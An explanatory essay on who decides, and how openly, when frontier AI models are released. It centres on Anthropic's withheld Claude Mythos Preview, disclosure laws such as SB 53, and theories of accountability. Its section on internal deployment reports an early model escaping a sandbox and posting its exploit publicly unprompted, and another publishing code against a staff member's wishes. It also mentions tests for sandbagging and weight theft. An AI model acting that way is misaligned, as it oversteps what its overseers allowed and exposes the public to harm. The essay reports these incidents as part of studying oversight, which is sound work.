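# Transparency, accountability and public voice in decisions to release frontier AI models

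## How a frontier model is released, and who decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build such models. When one of them has a new model, it must decide whether to make the model available outside the company, when, to whom and with what safeguards. For most models the company decides alone, although the US government has recently begun to intervene.

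A company can sell access to a frontier model to anyone, or give it only to selected organisations or users in a restricted release. Before either kind of release, the company's own staff normally use the model to work on its code and research. This internal deployment can go on for weeks while hardly anyone outside the company knows that the model exists.

Developers write two kinds of document that bear on a release decision, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks for their own rules. A system card reports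 a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and is usually published on the day of release. Developers can also revise their own frameworks. Anthropic's change log (2026) lists four versions of its policy that took effect between late February and late May 2026.

### From training to approval

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer it to the public. The case is a good example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the release procedure at length, including its failures. Other developers use their own versions of this procedure.

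In the first stage, training, the developer saves snapshots of the model and tests several of them, so its staff have a rough idea of the model's abilities well before training ends. Mythos Preview, for example, showed early signs of very strong general capabilities. At this stage only employees know about the model's abilities, and the company can still retrain or shelve the model, probably without the public ever hearing of it.

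The next step is internal deployment, which Anthropic used to begin as soon as staff judged a snapshot ready. For Mythos Preview, the company introduced its first 24-hour hold, during which only a small group had access, to get some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. A team of specialists in security, alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends) and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran roughly a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

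Anthropic concedes that the one-day hold missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later, in monitored use by staff. It says this was partly because the short window encouraged testers to look for blatant failures, and partly because the automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions. In one test of an early version, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being told to. Another early version was preparing some code for a member of staff and published it on the open web against that person's wishes.

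Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment, nearly all with early versions of the model, and eventually judged the risk manageable. It also admitted that it had not known how risky those versions were when it first gave them to staff. The internal deployment had effects outside the company before Anthropic announced the model. A company can cut off its employees' access in minutes, but it cannot be sure of removing what a model has put on the public internet.

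Meanwhile, specialists test for dangerous capabilities. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force at the time listed four areas of concern: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for the model to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research, especially AI research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in all four, though it was less confident in that conclusion for automated AI research than it had been for any earlier model.

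The alarm came from a fifth field, cybersecurity. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to stress-test its models, tried Mythos Preview one evening in February and was staggered by it. Some of the formal scores look less dramatic. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a rough description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

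The results on real software were much starker. Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos Preview at 181.

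METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that measure AI capabilities, tested the model before 7 April, as did government organisations. In one external test, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model failed in a test environment that imitated the systems that control industrial equipment.

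These testers learn more than anyone else outside the company, and they learn it before Anthropic decides whether to release the model. But Anthropic chose them, and it says it incorporated their results into its own risk assessment. Nothing in that arrangement, as Anthropic describes it, allowed a tester to block a release.

Then the company chooses safeguards. Public models usually have automated filters that detect dangerous requests and block them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the detectors running but let flagged cyber requests through so that trusted defenders could do their work. This made restricted access the main safeguard. Anthropic also chose this arrangement, and could have changed it at any time.

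The final step is approval. Under the policy in force in April, Anthropic's own experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for implementing the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment that depends on it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board, learn of the decision afterwards. The policy requires their prior approval only when the company justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its models add little to the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. Anthropic wrote these rules for its periodic risk reports, and it says that it generally follows the same process when a new model changes its assessment of the risks.

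Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although these rules did not require it to. The company said so in a footnote, and cyberattack is not among the four capabilities on the policy's list. In its account, the company wrote "we decided" and named nobody. The same two officers probably made or at least approved the decision, since the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving deployments, but this is an inference.

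Anthropic's change log shows that five days before the announcement, the company reworded the policy to make clear that it may pause development even where the policy does not require it to. It is equally free to lift a cyber restriction when it sees fit, since the policy did not require the restriction. The Trust has since gained some powers. It now gets regular briefings, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Under the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide.

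### Release and publication

Outside users had access to Mythos Preview before the public heard of the decision. On 7 April, Anthropic said that many of its partners had already been working with the model for several weeks. The full group included roughly 50 organisations, most of which make or maintain important software. The terms of access limited them to defensive security work.

How far a company can undo this step depends on how it delivers the model. Anthropic's partners reach Mythos Preview through the company's own service or through large cloud providers, so Anthropic can switch off access. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot do this, because copies will be on machines it does not control. Even when a company can switch off access, partners keep what they have already learned, such as flaws in other people's software.

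Anthropic published the documents last, all on 7 April, exactly six weeks after its staff began using the model. They were the Glasswing announcement, a system card of some 240 pages, a separate assessment of the risk that the model might act against its developer's wishes, and a technical post on the flaws. For flaws that nobody had yet repaired, the company published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a kind of fingerprint that will later let readers check that the description has not changed. It also promised a public report on the project's lessons within 90 days.

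Anthropic's disclosure was comparatively generous. The company was not making the model generally available and could have published far less. Several of the most embarrassing facts about the model, including the failure of the 24-hour review, are public only because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

### What outsiders could still change

A reader who objected to something in the system card on 7 April would have been too late to influence nearly every decision. Staff and partners already had the model. Anthropic had chosen the partners, so an organisation that thought its own software more critical than theirs could only ask to join. Anthropic had also decided how much cyber capability was too much for a public release, without a published rule that set the threshold in advance.

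Some outsiders could speak earlier. Testers reported their findings, and Anthropic was in what it called ongoing discussions with US officials about the model's cyber capabilities. The wider public had less information. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* mentions that information about the model had leaked before the announcement, but a leak reaches people only by accident and comes with no invitation to comment.

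Readers could still affect the next decision. Anthropic wrote that the findings would inform the release of future Claude models and their safeguards, and the company does sometimes act on outside comment. On 2 April it reworded two passages of the policy because readers of the February version had pointed out that they were unclear, though Anthropic said neither change significantly altered the policy's substance.

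Restricting a model's release gives some organisations a head start in computer security, and someone has to choose which ones. Those with access can find and repair their flaws first, while everyone else waits and hopes that no attacker gets hold of a comparable model in the meantime. If the company turns out to have been too careful, it can open access later, but the others will already have lost that time. People outside the company therefore have reason to want a say in the decision, even if withholding a model is the cautious choice and the easiest to reverse.

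About two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added guardrails, to the general public. It took the model down within days after the US government intervened, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported.

### Why it matters more in 2026

Companies have held models back before. In 2019, when several of Anthropic's founders still worked at OpenAI, OpenAI deemed GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards, too dangerous to release. The danger was then mostly conjecture about what people might do with fluent machine-written text, whereas in 2026 Anthropic could cite working exploits and software flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed.

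Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* stressed that the model's hacking abilities came from general progress, without any special training in hacking. If that is right, other developers should expect to face the same choice as their models improve. Restricted access is also becoming routine. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic announced three tiers of access to advanced cyber capabilities, for which security professionals must apply.

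Not everyone believes the warnings. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, mocked how quickly a model deemed too dangerous to release became a product anyone could buy, and noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply in between. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, which weakens the charge of inconsistency. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified, and adds that somebody apparently got around Fable's guardrails shortly after its release.

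Marcus's complaint is stronger if it is read as one about trust. Outsiders had no good way to check whether two months of work on safeguards had made the difference. If the danger was real, a private company was making choices about the security of software on which almost everyone depends. If the company had exaggerated the danger, its warning, which few people could verify, had still occupied officials in Washington and, on Marcus's account, enriched the company. Either way, there is reason to want someone outside the company to be able to ask questions.

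Even if Anthropic chose well in April, three questions remain. Does a company become answerable for a decision by publishing its reasons, even at such length? Does publishing them give the public any part in the decision? If not, who should have a part, and through what body?

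## Transparency: what is disclosed, when, and what it changes

Transparency means that outsiders can get information about a decision and the reasons for it. By that definition, Anthropic was unusually transparent about Mythos Preview. But people who read its documents on 7 April could do very little with them because of what the company had disclosed and when.

### Kinds of transparency

A developer can disclose its rules, its reasons, its evidence or the outcomes. Rules are the criteria it says it will apply, which make up most of a safety framework. Reasons explain a single decision, as Anthropic's Glasswing announcement did. Evidence is the material behind the decision, such as test results, testing methods and incident records. Outcomes cover who used the model after its release, what they used it for, and whether the safeguards worked.

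A company can disclose its release rules, its evidence or its reasons without disclosing the others. It might publish detailed rules but no evidence that it followed them, or extensive test results without saying which ones would have changed its decision. Anthropic gave plenty of reasons and evidence for withholding Mythos Preview, but it had not published a rule on cyber capability that readers could compare them with.

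If people learn of a plan before release, they can object while the company can still change it, but afterwards they can only judge it. A company usually discloses its rules first, because it tends to write its framework before it has the model in question. It usually publishes its reasons and evidence on release day.

How much to disclose also depends on the audience. A full description of an unrepaired software flaw would help attackers, so there is sometimes a good case for telling only a regulator, or for waiting. But organisations also have selfish reasons for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that nobody should take claims of trade secrecy at face value, and that such claims justify much less secrecy than people assume, because an organisation can disclose different things to different audiences at different stages. They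 write about algorithms that judge people, such as applicants for loans and jobs, but their argument also applies to frontier AI models. Anthropic's cryptographic hashes of unrepaired flaws are an example of staged disclosure, since they committed the company to a description it had not yet published.

The choice of audience matters most for internal deployment, because the public sees so little of it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should disclose information about the capabilities of internal models, how staff use them, the safeguards and the internal governance. They accept that disclosing some of this information carries risks, and they intend their list for private reports to regulators as well as public documents.

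### What the law requires

Until the end of 2025, disclosure of this kind was largely voluntary in the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has extra duties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* set out the main ones:

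| What the developer must disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | The public | At all times, with a yearly review; major changes within 30 days |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | The public | By the time of deployment |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use (large developers) | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
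| Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The public therefore gets the rules before release and the evidence on release day, but it gets nothing from the quarterly reports on internal deployment. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public, but according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments replaced these with confidential summaries for the state. When a model does something alarming while only staff are using it, as Mythos Preview did, the public will normally find out only if the company chooses to disclose it.

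California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law treats as large. Members of the public cannot sue over noncompliance, but employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers.

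A developer also risks a fine if it breaks its own framework. But the developer writes the framework, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to break, because a company can keep it without pausing.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which became law in December 2025, follows the same pattern. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in July 2026 with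 a law that also requires yearly outside audits. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the three laws as a de facto national standard.

SB 53's obvious weakness is verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

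A more sympathetic assessment reaches a similar conclusion. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. A year after the law passed, the guide still lists choices for California to make about which companies such rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It adds that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. On this account, the provisions on company risk management and disclosure are in force, but much of the system for verifying companies' claims has yet to be built.

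The Carnegie guide's contributors also show how small this field is. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### What developers disclose

The best-known attempt to measure how much developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a question about whether the company discloses a particular fact. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The team asked every company for a report on its practices and gathered the information itself for six of them, including Anthropic and xAI.

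The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but part of the fall is due to a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. This doesn't explain the whole fall, because AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

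The total score is only a rough guide to release decisions because it combines indicators that matter a great deal to them with others that matter for different reasons. The first group includes whether a company discloses its risk thresholds and which outsiders tested the model beforehand, and the second includes water use and pay for data workers. A company could therefore score high and still release a model recklessly, or get a mediocre score and be fairly careful.

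Most companies publish test results for capabilities and risks, but they often leave out the methods or give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memorized test material. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI shares no information about its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. The company has published a safety framework, but without this information readers have no evidence that it follows the framework.

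Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

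These scores are low, but the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear power and aviation have had decades of practice. They scored whether a document contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions. But they found that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so the low scores cannot all be due to the field's immaturity.

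Their most important finding is that vague wording weakens the commitments. Frameworks tend to use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the biggest steps, including a pause in development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. They define thresholds with words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Even a careful reader outside the company can't predict what it will do, or judge later whether it kept its promises.

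The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C+ in its July 2026 safety index. The institute's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### How disclosure is supposed to change behaviour

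Disclosure rules are much older than AI. Food companies must print nutritional labels and car makers must display safety ratings. The hope is that a shopper reads the label and buys a healthier soup, and that the manufacturer notices and changes the recipe. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who studied many such rules, found that they work only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the companies that disclose it. People have to read the information, understand it and be able to act on it, and their choices have to affect the company.

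In the 2023 essay *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Graham applied this experience to AI and warned that each of these steps can fail. Companies may publish information in a form that people cannot use. Busy consumers may have no real alternative, and even if they switch, the company may be unable or unwilling to reduce the risk.

Developers have sometimes released a model before publishing a report on it, or without publishing one. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available and published its model card, Google's version of a system card, only some weeks later. The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 now makes it riskier for developers to delay or omit the report for a model above the computing threshold. Few members of the public will read these reports, but they do not need to, because journalists and specialists read them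 on the public's behalf, much as analysts read company accounts for people with pensions.

Even specialists can struggle to understand what is disclosed. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that the ideal of transparency wrongly equates seeing with knowing. For example, a reader who knew only Mythos Preview's CyberGym score would have had little idea why Anthropic was so worried. The number of working Firefox exploits made the reason much clearer. The political scientist Jonathan Fox distinguished in 2007 between clear transparency, which reveals how an institution actually behaves, and opaque transparency, which produces documents that do not show this. Judging by the evidence from Stelling and colleagues, most safety frameworks are opaque in this sense.

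The analogy with food labels is weakest on what people can do with the information. A shopper who dislikes a food label can avoid the risk by not buying the product. But much of the danger from a model that can break into computers falls on people who have never bought it, and choosing another chatbot would not protect them. Business customers, investors, employees and lawmakers have more influence over developers, so disclosure about frontier models has to work mainly through them.

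Companies' responses to the transparency index suggest that some of them care about a public ranking. In 2023 the average score was 37. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and every company they had assessed before published something new. The average rose to 58. By 2025 the pressure had weakened, and several important companies no longer sent a report. Wan and colleagues noticed that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. That seems right, and it means that a ranking can get companies to meet a modest standard without giving them much reason to exceed it.

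### A promise that its author can rewrite

All this assumes that the published rules stay the same long enough to matter. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, until then the best-rated framework in the industry. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new text took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

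One reasonable defence of the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the world may get the same dangerous models a little later from people who take fewer precautions. It also makes sense to revise a policy from 2023, given how much has changed since. Anthropic published the new version and explained at length why it had loosened commitments that bound it regardless of what others did. This transparency let outsiders see that the pledge had gone, but gave them no way to keep it in place.

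In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks line by line and checked every significant change against the company's account of the revision. Anthropic's rewrite contained 86 significant changes. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated existing commitments, four strengthened them, and 26 added new ones.

Anthropic did not mention 27 of the 86 changes in its account, even in general terms. For another 31, it named the kind of commitment that had changed but not how it had changed. For example, readers of the account would not have learned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

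Some companies have done much worse than Anthropic at disclosing changes. xAI has published no account of its revisions. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of its threshold for automated AI research. The revised text refers only to "historical rates", and the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Across all the revisions for which companies published an account, a reader could not properly identify 64% of the significant changes from that account, and companies did not mention 30% even in general terms. Companies were also less open about changes that reflected badly on them. Of the changes that weakened a framework, 70% were hard or impossible to identify, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

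These figures are rough. Zhu worked alone with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, and no other person independently coded the changes. The models often disagreed about whether a vague announcement should count, which makes the 64% less reliable than the 30%. Zhu also makes no claim about motives. People who write a summary of a new policy may be keener to describe what they have added.

SB 53 does little about unannounced changes. It requires a company that changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, but readers need to know exactly what changed as well as why. Zhu found no drop in unannounced changes after the law took effect, but this is weak evidence because he had only eight revisions to compare. He proposes requiring companies to list each significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little effort, and Anthropic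 already does most of it when it publishes a marked-up version.

Even a perfect list would not stop the company from making the change. Anthropic's policy proposal *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) argued that a law would stop developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. SB 53 does roughly that by requiring large developers to have and publish a framework, but each company still decides how much to promise in it.

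### Transparency as a first step

Few defenders of these laws think disclosure is enough. In its 2025 proposal, Anthropic called transparency "a practical first step". It argued that rigid government standards would do harm because methods for testing models go out of date within months, whereas published frameworks and system cards could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether they need stricter rules. Anthropic would have required developers to certify that they follow their own frameworks and made it illegal to lie about their compliance. The company had an interest in the proposal, as it admitted that it and other leading developers already had similar practices, but that does not make the proposal wrong.

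*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, reached a similar position under the motto "trust but verify". According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, it recommended that companies disclose risks, including the results of their internal testing, and suggested a public register of AI incidents like those in aviation. Within weeks, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had built the report's recommendations into SB 53. The idea also has support on the right. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

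Disclosure has achieved a fair amount. Without it, nobody outside Anthropic would know that the 24-hour hold had failed, and Zhu would have had nothing to compare. Once a company has published a rule, an employee who sees colleagues break it can point to a specific public promise, and under SB 53 a materially false statement about compliance can lead to a fine. Companies also can't easily claim that a safeguard is impractical once a competitor has promised it.

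The best precedent for the first-step argument is company accounts. When Congress first made American companies disclose their finances in the 1930s, the rules did not standardise the reports or cover banks or railways. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called them "a modest first installment". Over the following decades, investors came to rely on the reports, accountants and rating agencies built businesses on them, and Congress tightened the rules after successive crises. Graham concludes that disclosure can work but may take years or decades of maintenance.

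The precedent is encouraging about disclosure, but its timescale is rather worrying. Anthropic rewrote the central commitments of its policy less than two and a half years after first publishing it, and AI companies now announce new models every few weeks. Financial disclosure also had an advantage from the beginning, because investors who disliked what they read could sell their shares. Readers of a system card have no comparable way to make the company pay attention unless someone with power over it takes up their complaint.

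## Accountability: who can demand an answer and impose a consequence

Mark Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and his definition is narrower than common usage. People often call a company accountable as a compliment, meaning roughly that it is open or well-behaved.

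Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition also fits a company that releases AI models. It gives four conditions:

1. Information: the company owes a particular forum an explanation of its decision, and is not free to withhold it.
2. Questioning: the forum can ask for more and challenge what the company has told it.
3. Judgement: the forum can reach a verdict on the decision, by some standard.
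4. Consequence: something that matters to the company can follow from the verdict.

The obligation in the first condition can be informal. A company can even impose it on itself, for example by inviting an audit. But if the company can give whatever account it likes, or none, nobody is holding it to account. The fourth condition requires only that a consequence is possible, so a forum that approves every decision may still be doing its job, provided it could have refused. The consequence need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman can usually only expose a failure and recommend a remedy, leaving parliament to put pressure on the minister.

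Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature, objects that "an actor and a forum" is a new name for an old idea, and that this definition blurs the difference between accountability and other constraints on power. The second objection has some merit, because if any journalist can be a forum, accountability starts to mean little. Requiring all four conditions restores most of the difference.

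It also distinguishes accountability from transparency, responsibility and liability. Transparency meets the first condition at most, because a company can publish information without having to answer to anyone. Responsibility is about who has a duty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of responsibility, but we can't tell from the title who can question the officer's decisions. Liability means that the law can make someone pay for a wrong. That is one possible consequence, but a company can pay a fine without explaining itself.

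Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, laws and financial incentives that direct people's conduct in advance. The US government exercised some control when it intervened over Fable 5. Whether it also held Anthropic to account depends on whether the company had to justify the release to officials who then judged it.

Accountability in this sense comes after a decision has been made. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, illustrate this with the US Constitution, which lets a president veto a law before it takes effect, whereas Congress impeaches an official for something already done. Accountability can still improve a decision, since people who expect to justify themselves tend to prepare. A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it publishes them, so this preparation is the only protection that accountability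 can offer against a mistaken decision to publish them.

### Accountable to whom?

The political scientists Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of accountability. Powerful people and organisations answer to those who gave them their power under the delegation model, and to those affected by how they use it under the participation model.

Their main example is the World Bank. Governments created it and fund it, and the most powerful ones control its board. When a senior official such as Joseph Stiglitz, the Bank's former chief economist, severely antagonised the US government, he had to leave. This is how accountability should work under the delegation model. But the Bank's policies also change the lives of poor people in borrowing countries, who cannot dismiss anyone. So the Bank's officials can sincerely believe they are closely supervised while their critics call the Bank unaccountable,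 because each side has a different relationship in mind.

In a democracy, the difference between the people who grant power and the people affected by it is largely hidden, because the citizens who elect a government also live under its decisions. Companies lack this overlap, since their shareholders entrust managers with money but the people affected by the managers' decisions may live anywhere.

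Suppose a listed company has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It gives the model to fifty large firms and turns down a group of hospitals. The company does not mislead its shareholders, who receive accounts, can ask questions at the annual meeting, and can vote against directors or sell their shares, so all four conditions hold for them. If the fifty firms pay well, the shareholders will probably approve. The hospitals' patients, whose records sit on software that nobody has used the model to check, get no explanation and have no one to complain to. The company therefore satisfies the delegation model but not the participation model.

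Grant and Keohane expect this to be the normal case. They see little reason to think shareholders will object when a firm benefits in ways that harm outsiders, so they do not accept accountability to shareholders as a substitute for accountability to the outside world. Some AI companies have boards with wider duties, but shareholders as such have no reason to ask the questions the patients would ask.

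One reply is that the public also delegates power to companies. Cofone and Strandburg argue that private decision-makers are, to varying degrees, agents of the public. If they are right, the patients belong in the delegation model too.

 

The public never appointed these companies, set no terms for them and cannot dismiss them. A simpler basis for the public's claim seems to be that the decision affects them. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough to give people a right to take part in a decision, anyone who buys petrol could join OPEC's deliberations. But a claim to an explanation is more modest than a claim to a vote, and easier to grant to a large, scattered group.

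### Why publishing is not enough

The argument that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company is accountable for a decision only if some forum can get an explanation, question it, judge it and bring about a consequence.
2. Publishing reasons gives readers an explanation, but does not oblige the company to answer their questions.
3. Publishing reasons gives readers no power over the company that they did not already have.
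4. So a company that publishes its reasons and does nothing else is not yet accountable for the decision.

Some scholars don't think accountability requires a consequence, only that the actor reports, justifies itself and debates with the forum it answers to. Bovens disagrees because he thinks the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely providing information. On either view, a company that only publishes information is not being held to account, because it has not entered into a debate.

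One objection to the second premise is that developers sometimes respond to readers, as Anthropic did when it clarified its policy in April. But Anthropic chose to respond, and it could have ignored a more hostile question, such as why one firm got access to Mythos Preview and its competitor did not.

The third premise is true but slightly understates the value of disclosure, which can help people use power they already have, for example by giving a customer who could always have left a reason to leave. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure lets the public supervise those who act for it and notice when they are serving themselves. In their scheme, though, a suspicious pattern of errors can trigger a duty to explain and to disclose more. Somebody must be able to impose that duty, so their proposal already includes a forum.

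Defenders of the present arrangements can still argue that readers have plenty of power. Customers can leave, journalists can embarrass a company, staff can resign and courts can award damages. If these groups already work as accountability forums, publication may be all that is missing.

### Markets, the press, staff and courts

Markets are strongest at imposing consequences. In the late 1990s activists attacked Nike over sweatshop labour at its contractors, although the company had not necessarily broken any law. Grant and Keohane cite the case to show how vulnerable firms with famous brands are to boycotts. Large customers and investors can also ask questions and expect a reply, but individual subscribers can't.

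Buyers and investors are weak judges because buyers mostly ask whether the product is good for them, and investors ask whether it will make money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for hope. The largest pension funds and asset managers own shares in nearly every large company, so a model that damages banks and hospitals also damages their other investments. This gives them an incentive to take a wider view, but by the paper's own account investors have more often priced in speed than risk. Some harms, such as a stranger reading a patient's file, may never affect a share price.

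Journalists can ask about anything and judge it by any standard they like, but the company can refuse to comment. The consequence they can impose is bad publicity, which hurts some companies much more than others. Such publicity also depends on which abuses happen to be exposed, and Grant and Keohane warn that these may not be the most important ones.

Publicity can also punish the wrong party. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil storage buoy, at sea, claiming that it contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that its estimate was far too high. A forum that can compel evidence should make fewer such mistakes.

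Staff have the best information, and many are competent to judge it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and stayed there, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The warnings may have helped, but he was free to ignore them. Managers can dismiss employees and have no duty to answer to them in return.

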